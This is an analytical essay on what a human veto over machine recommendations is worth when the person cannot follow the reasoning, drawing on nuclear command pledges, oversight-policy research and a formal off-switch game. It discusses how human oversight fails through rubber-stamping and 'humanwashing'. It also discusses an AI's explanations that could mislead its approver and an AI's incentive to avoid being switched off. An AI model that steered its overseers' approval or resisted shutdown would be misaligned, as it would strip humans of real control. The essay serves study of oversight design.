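# What a final human decision is worth when the person cannot evaluate the machine's reasoning

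## What is a final human decision that cannot evaluate the reasoning behind it?

A final human decision, or veto, is a person's power to allow or stop an action that a machine has recommended, without the power to change the recommendation. Laws, company rules and military doctrines often reserve this power to a person, usually to keep someone in charge of actions that could do serious harm. The arrangement is easy to defend when the person can check the machine's work. But many systems now reach their recommendations by calculations too long, fast or opaque for anyone in the room to follow. The rules often still reserve the decision to a person in these cases, though it is much less clear what that decision contributes.

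### The grid manager

Suppose a duty manager in the control room of a regional electricity grid has ten minutes to decide on a recommendation from an optimisation program. The program searches a huge number of switching plans for the one with the lowest expected cost, and it recommends disconnecting one district for two hours so that a transmission line elsewhere does not overload. The manager can only approve or refuse the plan. She cannot pick a smaller district, shorten the disconnection or ask for another plan. She also cannot follow the optimisation, because it involves trade-offs among thousands of constraints. Nothing she could read in ten minutes, or probably in ten days, would show her whether this district is the right one.

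There are four things she might try to judge, and it is easy to run them together.

One is the reasoning itself. Evaluating reasoning means judging whether the grounds for a recommendation support it. Here, she cannot work out whether the demand forecasts, the line limits and the program's way of weighing them favour cutting off this district.

She can still check the program's record. The control room logs earlier recommendations and what happened after operators followed them. If the program has done well on hot evenings before, she has a reason to trust it tonight. People often rely on this kind of evidence, as when a patient who cannot read a scan finds out how often the radiologist is right.

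The manager can also judge the predicted outcome. Suppose the program predicts that its plan will bring the load on the line below its limit but cut power to 40,000 people and a dialysis clinic. She can ask whether relieving the line justifies the outage. She might also have a colleague test the forecast with a different tool. Neither task requires her to know how the program found its plan.

She can also compare the advice with what she knows from other sources. Suppose a repair crew phoned at noon to report that it had taken the threatened line out of service, and the program's data do not show this. The recommendation would then protect a line that carries no current, and she would have a good reason to refuse it without understanding any of the optimisation.

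A person who can no longer evaluate the reasoning may keep the other three kinds of judgement, but they may be weakened. The log is little help on an evening unlike any before it. The forecast comes from the same program as the advice, and her outside knowledge may come from the same faulty sensors. How much of this judgement she keeps depends on the setting, and some settings are much worse than a control room. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, point out that there have been very few nuclear crises on which to train a model. Officials presumably therefore have almost no record by which to judge one. Even there, outside knowledge can help, as it did when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a false warning of American missiles in 1983.

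Su and colleagues also describe the "black box" problem, which is the difficulty of understanding how an AI model reaches a decision and how the input data shape its conclusions. They cite Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance, who argues that opacity in systems such as nuclear controls complicates decision-making and adds to doubts about a system's decisions in an emergency. Such doubt gives a person with a veto reason to hesitate over every recommendation, but it doesn't help her tell the bad ones from the good.

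### In the loop, on the loop

Two phrases dominate the policy debate. A human is *in the loop* when the action cannot proceed until a person approves it, and *on the loop* when the action proceeds unless a supervising person stops it. Armed forces use versions of both. In the usual military definition, a human is in the loop if the weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, from the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, traces this definition to the US Department of Defense in 2012.

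The practical difference is what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose the grid manager faints. If she was in the loop, the district keeps its power and the line may fail. If she was on the loop, the district loses power when her ten minutes run out. Either default can be the dangerous one, and a designer has to choose between them without knowing the circumstances in advance.

Neither phrase conveys how much the person understands or how much she can change. A finer classification is useful for the latter. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) built one in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, using computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute in principle. They started from the oracle machine, a program that pauses at certain points, sends a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continues with whatever answer comes back. They treat the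 human as the oracle and do not assume that this person is right, or even consistent from one day to the next.

In Chiodo and colleagues' model, it matters whether the machine ever asks a "real query". A query is real only if different answers would lead to different sets of possible outputs. The person can always reply with an emergency stop, which halts the machine with no output, but this option alone does not make a query real.

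They then distinguish three arrangements:

- In *trivial monitoring* the machine asks no real queries. The person can let the process finish or halt it, and has no other influence on the result.
- In *endpoint action* the machine asks exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- In *involved interaction* the machine asks more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance, and the work passes back and forth.

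Their example is a route planner in a car. If the planner shows one route for the driver to accept or reject, the interaction is trivial monitoring. If it shows several routes and the driver picks one, the interaction is endpoint action. In an involved interaction, the driver takes part from the start, choosing where and when to travel and later the type of route and the number of stops.

A veto is a case of the single route. Let *M(x)* be the plan that the grid program computes from the evening's data *x*. If the manager approves, the output is *M(x)*, and if she refuses, there is no output. The definition excludes refusals, so the set of possible outputs is {*M(x)*}, which has one member regardless of how good her judgment is. With a menu of three plans, the set would be {*M*₁*(x)*, *M*₂*(x)*, *M*₃*(x)*}, and her answer would determine which plan the grid carries out.

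This can look odd, because nothing happens until the manager approves, which puts her in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues themselves match trivial monitoring with supervision on the loop. Yet by the ordinary definition, a driver who has to accept a route before the car sets off is in the loop too. "In" and "on" describe what happens by default when the person is silent, while the three-way classification describes how far her answer can shape the result. A manager can therefore be in the loop, which sounds like the stricter label, and still have the weakest kind of influence in the three-way classification.

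"Trivial" here is a claim about computation, and Chiodo and colleagues still describe the power to stop a process as a crucial safety role. The convention that a halt is not an output leaves out little in the case of a route planner, where the driver just stays at home. It leaves out more on the power grid, where a refusal may be followed by an overloaded line and a wider blackout. With a nuclear launch, nearly everybody hopes for no output. The classification captures how little a veto can shape the output, but it doesn't measure how much the veto can prevent.

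Chiodo and colleagues argue that each real query opens the black box a little, because a person can read the question and learn something about what the machine is doing at that moment. Many queries turn one large black box into a chain of smaller ones. If the grid program had asked the manager at the outset whether the dialysis clinic could run on its own generator, she would have learned that the clinic mattered to the plan. A bare veto gives her no such information, so part of her ignorance comes from the design of her role and not from the mathematics. Chiodo and colleagues advise designers to aim for more than trivial monitoring where possible, though they also find that closer interaction makes it harder to say who was responsible for the result.

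The number of questions a machine asks does not measure how much control a person has. Chiodo and colleagues observe that a planner could ask the driver twenty yes-or-no questions, or print every combination of answers and let her choose from the list at the end. In the formal scheme, the twenty questions are equivalent to one endpoint action. In practice, the list would have 2²⁰ entries, a little over a million, and no driver could use it. Offering several options may also add little control. If all three of the grid program's plans cut off the same district for the same two hours, choosing among them gives the manager no more control than a veto over a single plan.

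### The nuclear commitments

The best-known promises to leave a decision to humans concern nuclear weapons. Governments have made several of them at meetings under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members hold a review conference roughly every five years. The texts are similar but differ in what they reserve for humans. The wording below is as the Arms Control Association reports it.

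| Date | Who | What they reserve to people | Does it cover what informs the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France, in a joint paper for the NPT conference | "human control and involvement" in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
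| Fiscal 2025 | US Congress, in section 1638 of the defence act | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President", which AI "should not compromise" | No |
| May 2026 | United States, in its national report to the NPT conference | a human "in the loop" for "informing and executing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use | Yes |
| 2026 | Russia, in its national report (unofficial translation) | "a decisive role" for human involvement and judgement "in the field of nuclear weapons" | Not stated |
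| 2026 | France, in its national report | the commitment of August 2022, which the report recalls | Yes, by reference |

Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use the weapons. A leader who approved a machine's recommendation after reading only its first line would apparently satisfy their statement. In section 1638, Congress addressed a later stage, in which a person must act before the president's decision takes effect. That is a real barrier to a machine launching weapons by itself, but it doesn't affect how the president decides.

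The joint paper of 2022 and the American report of 2026 also cover the actions that inform the decision, presumably including reading warning data and drafting options. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, warns that AI tools may distort both the information leaders use and the choices they consider, and that commanders under pressure may receive menus of options generated by an algorithm. A leader who picks from such a menu formally takes an endpoint action, but the algorithm has already determined the options. If only one looks tolerable, the leader can do little more than accept or veto it.

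None of these texts, however, specifies what the human must understand. "Involvement" in informing a decision could mean an analyst checking each radar track against other sensors, or an officer forwarding a summary. According to the Arms Control Association, there are no agreed definitions, constraints or guidelines for the use of AI tools in nuclear operations. Su and colleagues found that states had not fully specified which actions must be reserved for humans, and that each country has its own idea of human control, which might mean a human in the loop, a human on the loop or some other arrangement. The definition affects whether missiles could launch if no human responds.

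Chinese usage shows how loose the terms are. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, judges that the Chinese meaning of "human control" remains unclear. She also notes that Xi spoke specifically of nuclear weapons, but a year later a Chinese white paper of November 2025 returned to a broader formula about control over "relevant weapon systems". American usage is more settled, but the United States promises human control over nuclear decisions and only "human judgement" over the use of force with conventional weapons. Saalman suggests that this difference could complicate the rules for weapons that can carry either kind of warhead.

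Russia has gone further and opposed the terms themselves. In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, described by the Arms Control Association, Russian officials accepted human control as an important constraint on weapons with AI. But they objected to writing terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, saying that international law does not clearly define them. Russia has a point about the definitions, but without any such term, it would be hard for an agreement to require that the person in charge understand anything.

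Diplomats have come closer to a specification in their talks on autonomous conventional weapons. Su and colleagues summarise a 2024 United Nations report on what states think the human operators of such weapons need. The list includes sufficient information about the weapon's capabilities and the context of its use, and the ability to exercise judgement, limit targets, duration and area, modify the mission, and interrupt or deactivate the system. This is far more than a veto, but the information covers the weapon and the situation, so an operator could have all of it and still be unable to follow how the system came to propose a particular target.

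The most recent diplomacy has not filled the gap. The 2026 NPT conference ended without consensus on an outcome document (Perry World House, *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape*, 2026). On 19 October, an Indian delegate, Manish Tewari, told a United Nations disarmament debate that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons (News India Times, *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*, 2026). His formula, like that of Biden and Xi, does not address what informs the decision.

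For a few weeks in the autumn, a more specific commitment looked possible. China, Russia and the United States were discussing a joint pledge to limit AI in nuclear command and control, with Russia the more cautious party, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in Fakti's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals*. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Their joint text, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI or human control. The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the nuclear language "modest and non-committal" in *From declaration to feasibility*. That same month, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) set out the task of turning a broad political principle into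 operational safeguards, which has yet to be done.

### The question and five answers

In both the nuclear promises and the case of the manager's two buttons, someone has reserved the final decision for a human but has not required, or could not require, that this person be able to evaluate the reasoning. The veto's residual value is whatever it still adds when the person cannot do so. On the ceremonial view, it has hardly any, because such a veto improves few outcomes and mainly gives the appearance of human control. There are five possible replies to this view, and any of them might hold where the others fail.

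1. The person makes different errors from the machine, so she will stop some bad recommendations that the machine could not have caught by itself.
2. She can sometimes check the outcome directly, much as anyone can try a key in a lock without knowing how the locksmith cut it.
3. Her step costs time and limits how many actions can go ahead, and this friction may protect people whatever she decides.
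4. Her decision gives the people it affects an identifiable person who has to answer for it and bear the consequences.
5. Some decisions are rightful only if a human being with the proper authority makes them, even where a machine would choose just as well.

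## Why do critics call such a decision a ceremony?

Critics who call such a decision a ceremony make three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that the power to veto changes almost nothing, because a person with no grounds for refusing a recommendation will approve it. The second is that the recommendations the person does refuse are no more likely to be bad than the ones they approve. The third is that the veto does harm, because giving a person the final decision makes a flawed system look supervised.

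### The approval claim

The strongest form of this claim applies even if the grid manager is careful and conscientious. The program has usually been right, she can't follow the optimisation, and nothing she can see distinguishes tonight's plan from the earlier ones. Her best guess is that the plan is good, so she approves it. She will approve tomorrow's plan for the same reason, and could work at that console for thirty years without having a reason to refuse one.

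Her job also gives her a reason to approve the plan. If she refuses and the line fails, she will have to explain why she overrode a program that her employer bought because it plans better than she does. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rosenberg (1980) argued that the incomprehensibility of computer systems is strongly related to the need to trust them. If so, the manager's approval is weak evidence of what she thinks of the plan.

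The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of the argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960). He argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in, and that people can therefore interfere with it whenever they like. His counterexample was a machine that learned to play draughts. Simple game-playing machines gave numerical weights to factors such as the pieces gained and their mobility, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning machine also reviewed past games and adjusted the weights to fit the wins better. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the draughts machine could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it.

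Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine. But understanding it could take far longer than the machine needs to finish its task, possibly years or generations, so human criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a driver who reacts too late to keep the car from hitting a wall.

This point about speed applies only partly to a veto. It fits a human on the loop, who has to intervene in a process that is already running. The grid program waits for the manager's answer, so it can't act before she decides. But the wait helps her only if she can learn something relevant in that time, and ten minutes is too short to understand the optimisation.

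Wiener's other argument applies even when people have time to act. He wrote that being able to change the machine's course is not enough to avoid a disaster, because people may lack the information that would lead them to consider doing so. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient can't sense the body's position and so can't stand up. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner could go bankrupt from unsold stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner had plenty of time to stop the factory, and presumably the power to do so, but he didn't know that he should.

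Wiener also compared the problem to slavery. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Wiener supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated the actions of less intelligent Roman owners. Such an owner could refuse any suggestion, but this power would have done him little good if he couldn't tell which suggestions to refuse. Wiener advised being quite sure of the purpose put into a machine before starting it if nobody will be able to intervene effectively afterwards, which places the important human decision well before the veto.

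Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued on moral grounds that there are tasks computers ought not to be made to do, whether or not they can. He made this argument in the preface to his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, which the magazine *Computers and People* (1976) reprinted. He was not writing about vetoes there, but if choosing whom to bomb is one of these tasks, a person who approves the computer's choice without any judgement of their own follows his principle only in form.

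The weak step in the approval claim is its assumption that the person has "no grounds for refusing". Someone who can't evaluate the machine's reasoning may still have other grounds, such as the repair crew's report that the threatened line was already out of service. The claim is therefore strongest only when none of the program's record, its forecast and the person's outside knowledge is informative.

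### The noise claim

People with a veto do sometimes refuse, but the noise claim is that they are as likely to refuse a good recommendation as a bad one. In symbols, *h* = *f*, where the hit rate, *h*, is the share of bad recommendations that a person refuses, and the false-refusal rate, *f*, is the share of good ones that she refuses. If the manager refuses one plan in ten without being able to tell good from bad, on average she stops a tenth of the bad plans and a tenth of the good ones. Her refusal is then no evidence that a plan is bad, and such refusals provably never do better than the better of two fixed rules, approving everything or refusing everything.

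Some rules encourage people to reject an algorithm's recommendation without a reason. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents and compared their assumptions with research on how people use algorithms. Under some of the guidance, including advice from the UK Information Commissioner's Office, regulators should treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An office under such a rule needs some disagreements on file, and its staff can produce them even if they can't tell which cases deserve one.

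Green goes further than the noise claim and concludes that people typically misjudge when to depart from an algorithm's advice. In the studies he cites, people discount accurate recommendations and rely on inaccurate ones. London police judged facial-recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. They also often made harsher decisions about Black defendants than about white defendants with the same risk score.

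Green's explanation draws on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "ironies of automation". An organisation adopts a machine because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to catch the machine's mistakes. Green adds that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

If people's refusals are worse than chance, calling them noise is too mild. A person who refuses good recommendations more often than bad ones has *f* greater than *h*. Her refusal is evidence that the recommendation was sound, and her employer would do better to ignore her refusals. But the evidence from the courts doesn't quite establish that refusals are worse than chance. A judge who detains someone the tool would release may be misjudging the risk, or may place more weight on public safety than the tool's designers did. The harsher treatment of Black defendants than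 of others with the same score is much harder to defend as a difference in priorities.

Green also reports a case that goes against his conclusion. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare staff use a tool that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Their vetoes evidently carried information, so the claim that vetoes are noise can't be true of every veto.

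The value of a final human decision may depend a good deal on the relative skill of the person and the machine. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced performance when the AI was better than the humans and improved it when the AI was not. The studies covered many kinds of collaboration besides a bare veto, but the pattern gives reason to doubt that a weaker judge will improve a stronger one.

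### The cover claim

Critics argue that a final human decision can provide cover for a bad system. If it reassures legislators, agency heads and the public about a system they ought to reject or repair, it does harm even when the person deciding never makes a result worse.

Green's 41 documents included 23 proposed or passed laws, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice and child welfare. He sorted them by the role they assign to the human.

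| What the documents emphasise | Number | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions "based solely on automated processing" | 20 | Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Any nominal human step is enough to avoid the limits |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions, which requires a human to make the final decision in high-impact cases | People tend to override algorithms in harmful ways |
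| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful", and the usual ingredients either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

He drew two findings from this survey. The first is that people can't reliably perform the oversight that any of these policies requires. The second is that, as a result, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them and shift blame from an agency's leaders to its front-line staff.

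Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The court worried about the tool's errors and biases but allowed judges to consult it in sentencing, provided they kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about it. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use a score if it may inform only decisions a judge would have reached anyway. To improve sentences, the score has to influence them, and then the court's worries apply. In his view, judicial discretion let the court set aside its doubts about the tool without resolving them.

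Allegheny County's human services department similarly said the child-welfare tool would have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because staff were willing to use their own discretion. This reassurance had some basis, since staff often did override the tool's errors.

Green shows that officials cite human discretion when they defend an algorithm, and he gives reasons to doubt that the discretion works. But the human step provides cover only if, without it, somebody would have rejected the algorithm, improved it or watched it more closely. A survey of policy documents can't establish that. It seems likely in *Loomis*, where the court made discretion a condition of using the tool. It is less clear for an agency under pressure to cut costs, which might have bought the software anyway.

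Green wants an agency to justify in writing both its use of an algorithm and any human oversight it proposes, with evidence that the oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm. An agency could no longer cite a human veto as a safeguard without that evidence. Green doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms run alone.

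*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human is in the loop from whether a human appears to be, two questions that people usually treat as one. One of the four combinations is "skeuomorphic humanity", in which a human appears to be in the loop but isn't. A skeuomorph is a design feature left over from an older technology, like the shutter click on a phone camera that has no shutter.

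Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of a clerk at a motor-vehicle office who turns a driver away because the proof of insurance is on a phone and not on paper. The driver sees a person and assumes a good argument might work, but the clerk has no authority to make an exception. They identify a harm to the individual, who wastes effort on an appeal that can't succeed, and a harm to the public, which can't properly debate whether to automate a decision if it thinks a human is still making it.

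Unlike the clerk, who cannot override the rules, the grid manager can stop the plan. It is therefore true that she is formally in the loop, but the public may assume that she has checked the plan and found it sound. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention this kind of case in passing, noting that people may know a human is present but misperceive the role. Her case may also be harder to expose than the clerk's, because she could have refused the plan.

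Organisations also have a motive to encourage the mistake. Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language that uses a human in the loop to make a system look good. They note that some GDPR protections apply only to solely automated decisions, so adding a person can take a system outside those rules. A veto can therefore benefit the organisation operating the system even if it protects nobody else. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has evidence that the human has it.

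A human face on an automated process is sometimes good. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention dying patients, who may want to hear their prognosis from a person even if a machine made it. But that doctor is there to comfort the patient, whereas a person with a veto is supposed to be there for safety. A false belief about safety is much more dangerous.

### Approval without judgement

Baum and Laux (2026) go further in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* and deny that empty approval counts as oversight at all. They call a human in the loop a gate and a human on the loop a switch. A compulsory sign-off is a gate, even when it has become routine.

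A person can be required to approve a system's decisions without overseeing it. Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and to intervene if necessary to reduce its risks substantially. A person who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without real judgement, doesn't meet this definition. Baum and Laux add that an overseer, in that role, stands outside the process. The manager whose approval the program needs is part of that process, so overseeing it would be a second job, which may conflict with the first.

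A well-prepared person who can stop a system may protect the public better than one who must approve each decision, even though a human in the loop sounds like the stricter safeguard. Baum and Laux argue that the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions seems to require this kind of approval, which rubber-stamping can satisfy. The EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems effectively.

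Their definition requires the person to be able to reduce risk, but not to follow the machine's reasoning. A manager who can't evaluate the optimisation but does check which lines are carrying current might qualify. The definition therefore excludes only people who approve without judgement, which is a narrower failure than approving without understanding.

In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman imagined a future in which AI systems mostly do what people intend but outperform them at almost every job, so companies have strong reasons to hand decisions over. He proposed that an AI should ask for human approval before any consequential action, such as making a very large transaction or firing someone. The person would have to understand the rationale, costs and benefits rather than just press "OK", and the AI might have to teach her the background and quiz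 her on it.

Schulman's rule is meant to address the critics' complaint about bare approval by restoring the missing understanding. But the system asking for approval also writes the lesson and sets the quiz. A high mark shows that the person has understood the AI's account of its plan, but that account could still be wrong or incomplete. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more even when the recommendations were wrong, or when the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked. Schulman assumes that the AI is basically trying to do what people want, which makes deliberate deception less of a worry, but the AI could still make an honest mistake that appears in both the plan and the lesson.

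The rule is also severe when teaching fails. If the grid manager can't learn the rationale in ten minutes, the program isn't allowed to disconnect the district, even if the plan is excellent.

Schulman called the idea preliminary and deeply flawed. He expected a lot of pressure to drop the rule because it would slow things down. But he worried most that regulators would use it to stop AI systems from doing work they should be able to do. He compared this to the New York subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. Companies might therefore drop the rule where it matters most, while governments might keep it to protect jobs that no longer need a person.

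### How the three claims come apart

One of the three claims can be true while another is false. Suppose a manager approves 999 of 1,000 plans and refuses the one that would have cut off a dialysis clinic to protect a line already out of service. She has changed almost none of the decisions, but her veto was well worth having. Baum and Laux make the related point that a supervisor who watches and deliberately does not step in is not idle if she would have stopped a defective output.

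A second manager refuses 200 of 1,000 plans, more or less at random, because an auditor has complained about her low override rate. She changes many outcomes, so it would be false to say that she simply approves the machine's plans. But her refusals are still worthless, and harmful if most of the plans were good. An inspector who compared only the two managers' refusal rates would probably pick the wrong one as the real supervisor.

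The claim that human oversight gives cover to the people who chose the algorithm is separate from the claim that it fails to catch errors. Green argues that even if oversight did catch errors reliably, it would still make agency leaders and vendors less accountable for choosing the algorithm. A veto can therefore do harm even when it is useful. If the grid company tells the public plainly that its managers cannot assess the plans they approve, even a useless veto need not provide cover.

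## When can a veto reduce expected harm?

A veto reduces expected harm when the harm a person prevents by stopping bad recommendations exceeds the harm she causes by stopping good ones. This depends on how common bad recommendations are, how much damage they cause and how well she can tell them apart from good ones.

### The value of a veto

Let *p* be the chance that a recommended plan is bad, *L* the loss from carrying out a bad plan and *G* the gain from carrying out a good one. Both *L* and *G* are measured against refusing the plan, so a refusal counts as zero. For the grid manager, *G* therefore includes the damage that an overloaded line would do, on average, if she refused a good plan.

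If she approves everything, the average result per decision is

(1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*.

If she uses her veto, a share 1 − *f* of the good plans and a share 1 − *h* of the bad ones still go ahead, where *h* is her hit rate and *f* her false-refusal rate. The average result is then

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*G* − *p*(1 − *h*)*L*.

Subtracting the result of approving everything leaves the value of the veto:

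*phL* − (1 − *p*)*fG*.

Here *phL* is the harm she prevents and (1 − *p*)*fG* is the benefit she throws away. The veto beats approving everything only if

*h*/*f* > (1 − *p*)*G* / (*pL*).

The ratio *h*/*f* is how many times likelier she is to refuse a bad plan than a good one.

Suppose that one grid plan in 1,000 is bad, a good plan produces 1 unit of benefit, and a bad one does 100 units of harm. A veto then helps only if the manager's refusal rate for bad plans is more than 0.999/0.1, or about 10, times her refusal rate for good ones. If she refuses half of the bad plans and 2% of the good ones, the ratio is 25 and her veto gains about 0.030 units per decision. If she refuses only a tenth of the bad plans and still refuses 2% of the good ones, the ratio is 5 and her veto loses about 0.010 units per decision.

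The manager with a ratio of 5 does much better than chance, but the region would still be better off without her veto. Over 10,000 evenings, she stops one of the ten bad plans, which prevents 100 units of harm. She also stops about 200 good plans, which causes about 200 units of harm.

The person's job gets harder as the machine improves. If the program improves until only one plan in 10,000 is bad, the threshold rises to about 100. Even the manager who catches half of the bad plans now loses about 0.015 per decision. An organisation that upgrades its software but leaves the veto with the same person could turn a useful veto into a harmful one without noticing.

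The calculation treats *L* as an average and assumes that she is equally likely to catch any bad plan. Her veto is worth more than the calculated value if she tends to catch the worst plans, and less if those plans are the hardest to spot. Experiments can measure *h* and *f*, but *p* and *L* are much harder to estimate for disasters that have rarely or never happened.

### Refusals unrelated to quality

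If the noise claim is true of the manager, *h* and *f* equal the same number, *r*. Approving every plan gives an average result of *V* = (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. She refuses a plan with probability *r*, and the result is then zero. Otherwise the plan goes ahead and is worth *V* on average, because her refusals have not changed the mix of good and bad plans. The overall average is therefore (1 − *r*)*V*.

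Refusing everything is worth zero and approving everything is worth *V*, and (1 − *r*)*V* can't be more than the larger of the two. Uninformed refusals therefore never beat the better of these two fixed rules, neither of which needs a person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about a robot whose off switch is pressed at random. The robot could always do at least as well by acting or by switching itself off.

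This matters for the common argument that some decisions are so dangerous that a human must make them. Raising *L* makes it worse to approve everything, and in the grid example *V* turns negative once the loss from a bad plan exceeds 999. But raising *L* doesn't improve the manager's judgement. The table gives the average result per decision at three values of *L*, with *p* = 0.001, *G* = 1 and every manager refusing 2% of good plans.

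| Policy | *L* = 100 | *L* = 500 | *L* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0.899 | 0.499 | −9.001 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Veto, *h* = 0.02 (unrelated to quality) | 0.881 | 0.489 | −8.821 |
| Veto, *h* = 0.1 | 0.889 | 0.529 | −8.021 |
| Veto, *h* = 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.729 | −4.021 |

When *L* is 10,000, even the manager who refuses at random improves on approving everything by 0.18 per decision, but refusing everything improves on it by 9. She would therefore look like a success if she were compared only with the unsupervised program. Catastrophic stakes alone are a reason to refuse by default, and letting a person approve plans is justified only if someone shows that she can tell good plans from bad. At these stakes, a manager who refuses 2% of good plans would have to catch more than 90% of the bad ones to do better than a flat ban.

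A government that relies on nuclear deterrence would presumably object that a flat ban is dangerous too, because a promise never to launch might invite an attack. In these terms, it is claiming that *G* is also enormous. If that were true, it would weaken the case for always refusing, but it wouldn't show that the leader can tell a sound recommendation to launch from an unsound one.

### Weak signals and fewer bad plans

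A weak signal can make a veto useful if errors do enough harm. The manager who catches a tenth of the bad plans loses 0.010 per decision when *L* is 100. When *L* is 500, the threshold falls to about 2 and she gains 0.030. When *L* is 999, approving everything and refusing everything are equally good, the threshold is 1, and any judgement better than chance helps. A second sensor or a phone call to the repair crew might be enough to give her that.

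This works only until *L* reaches 999. Above that, refusing every plan is better than approving every plan, so the signal has to be good enough to justify the plans she approves. A weak signal is therefore most useful when the choice between using the machine's recommendations and not using them at all is close.

A veto can also help before anyone submits a plan. If the engineers who prepare the program's data expect the manager to refuse bad plans, they may check their work more carefully, which would lower *p*. Approving every plan gives a result of *G* − *p*(*G* + *L*), so any reduction in *p* improves that result by (*G* + *L*) times the reduction. The manager's own refusals then change the result by *phL* − (1 − *p*)*fG*, using the new *p*, which can be positive or negative.

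Suppose the manager again has *h* = 0.1, *L* is back at 100, and the prospect of her veto cuts bad plans from ten in 10,000 to eight. The reduction is worth 101 × 0.0002, or about 0.020 per decision. Her refusals now lose about 0.012, so the arrangement gains about 0.008. The arrangement breaks even if the number of bad plans falls by about 11%. A study that counted only the plans she refused would miss the reduction in bad plans.

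### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were studying a different question, which is why a machine would let anyone switch it off. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human, *U*, it doesn't know. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for the human. Its incentive to wait is therefore the value of her veto, measured against the better of acting and switching off:

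Δ = E[π(*U*)*U*] − max{E[*U*], 0}.

Here E means the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(*U*) is the chance that the human allows an action of value *U*.

The main theorem assumes that the human is rational: she allows the action exactly when it isn't bad for her. Under that assumption, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad for her. The robot can be highly confident and still have a reason to wait, because a refusal would show that it was wrong.

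*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. He believes that its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking outright is worth 10 on average. If he asks, Alice says yes with probability 0.6, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. In the notation of the grid example, *p* is 0.4, *L* is 20 and *G* is 30. Alice makes no mistakes, so her veto is worth *pL* = 8.

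Alice's veto in the game is valuable even though she doesn't evaluate Rob's reasoning. She doesn't need to know how he searched for hotels or why he picked this one. But the game also assumes that she knows how good the outcome would be, which the grid manager doesn't know. The manager may know exactly how much she would mind cutting off a dialysis clinic, and still not know whether the line would have held without the plan.

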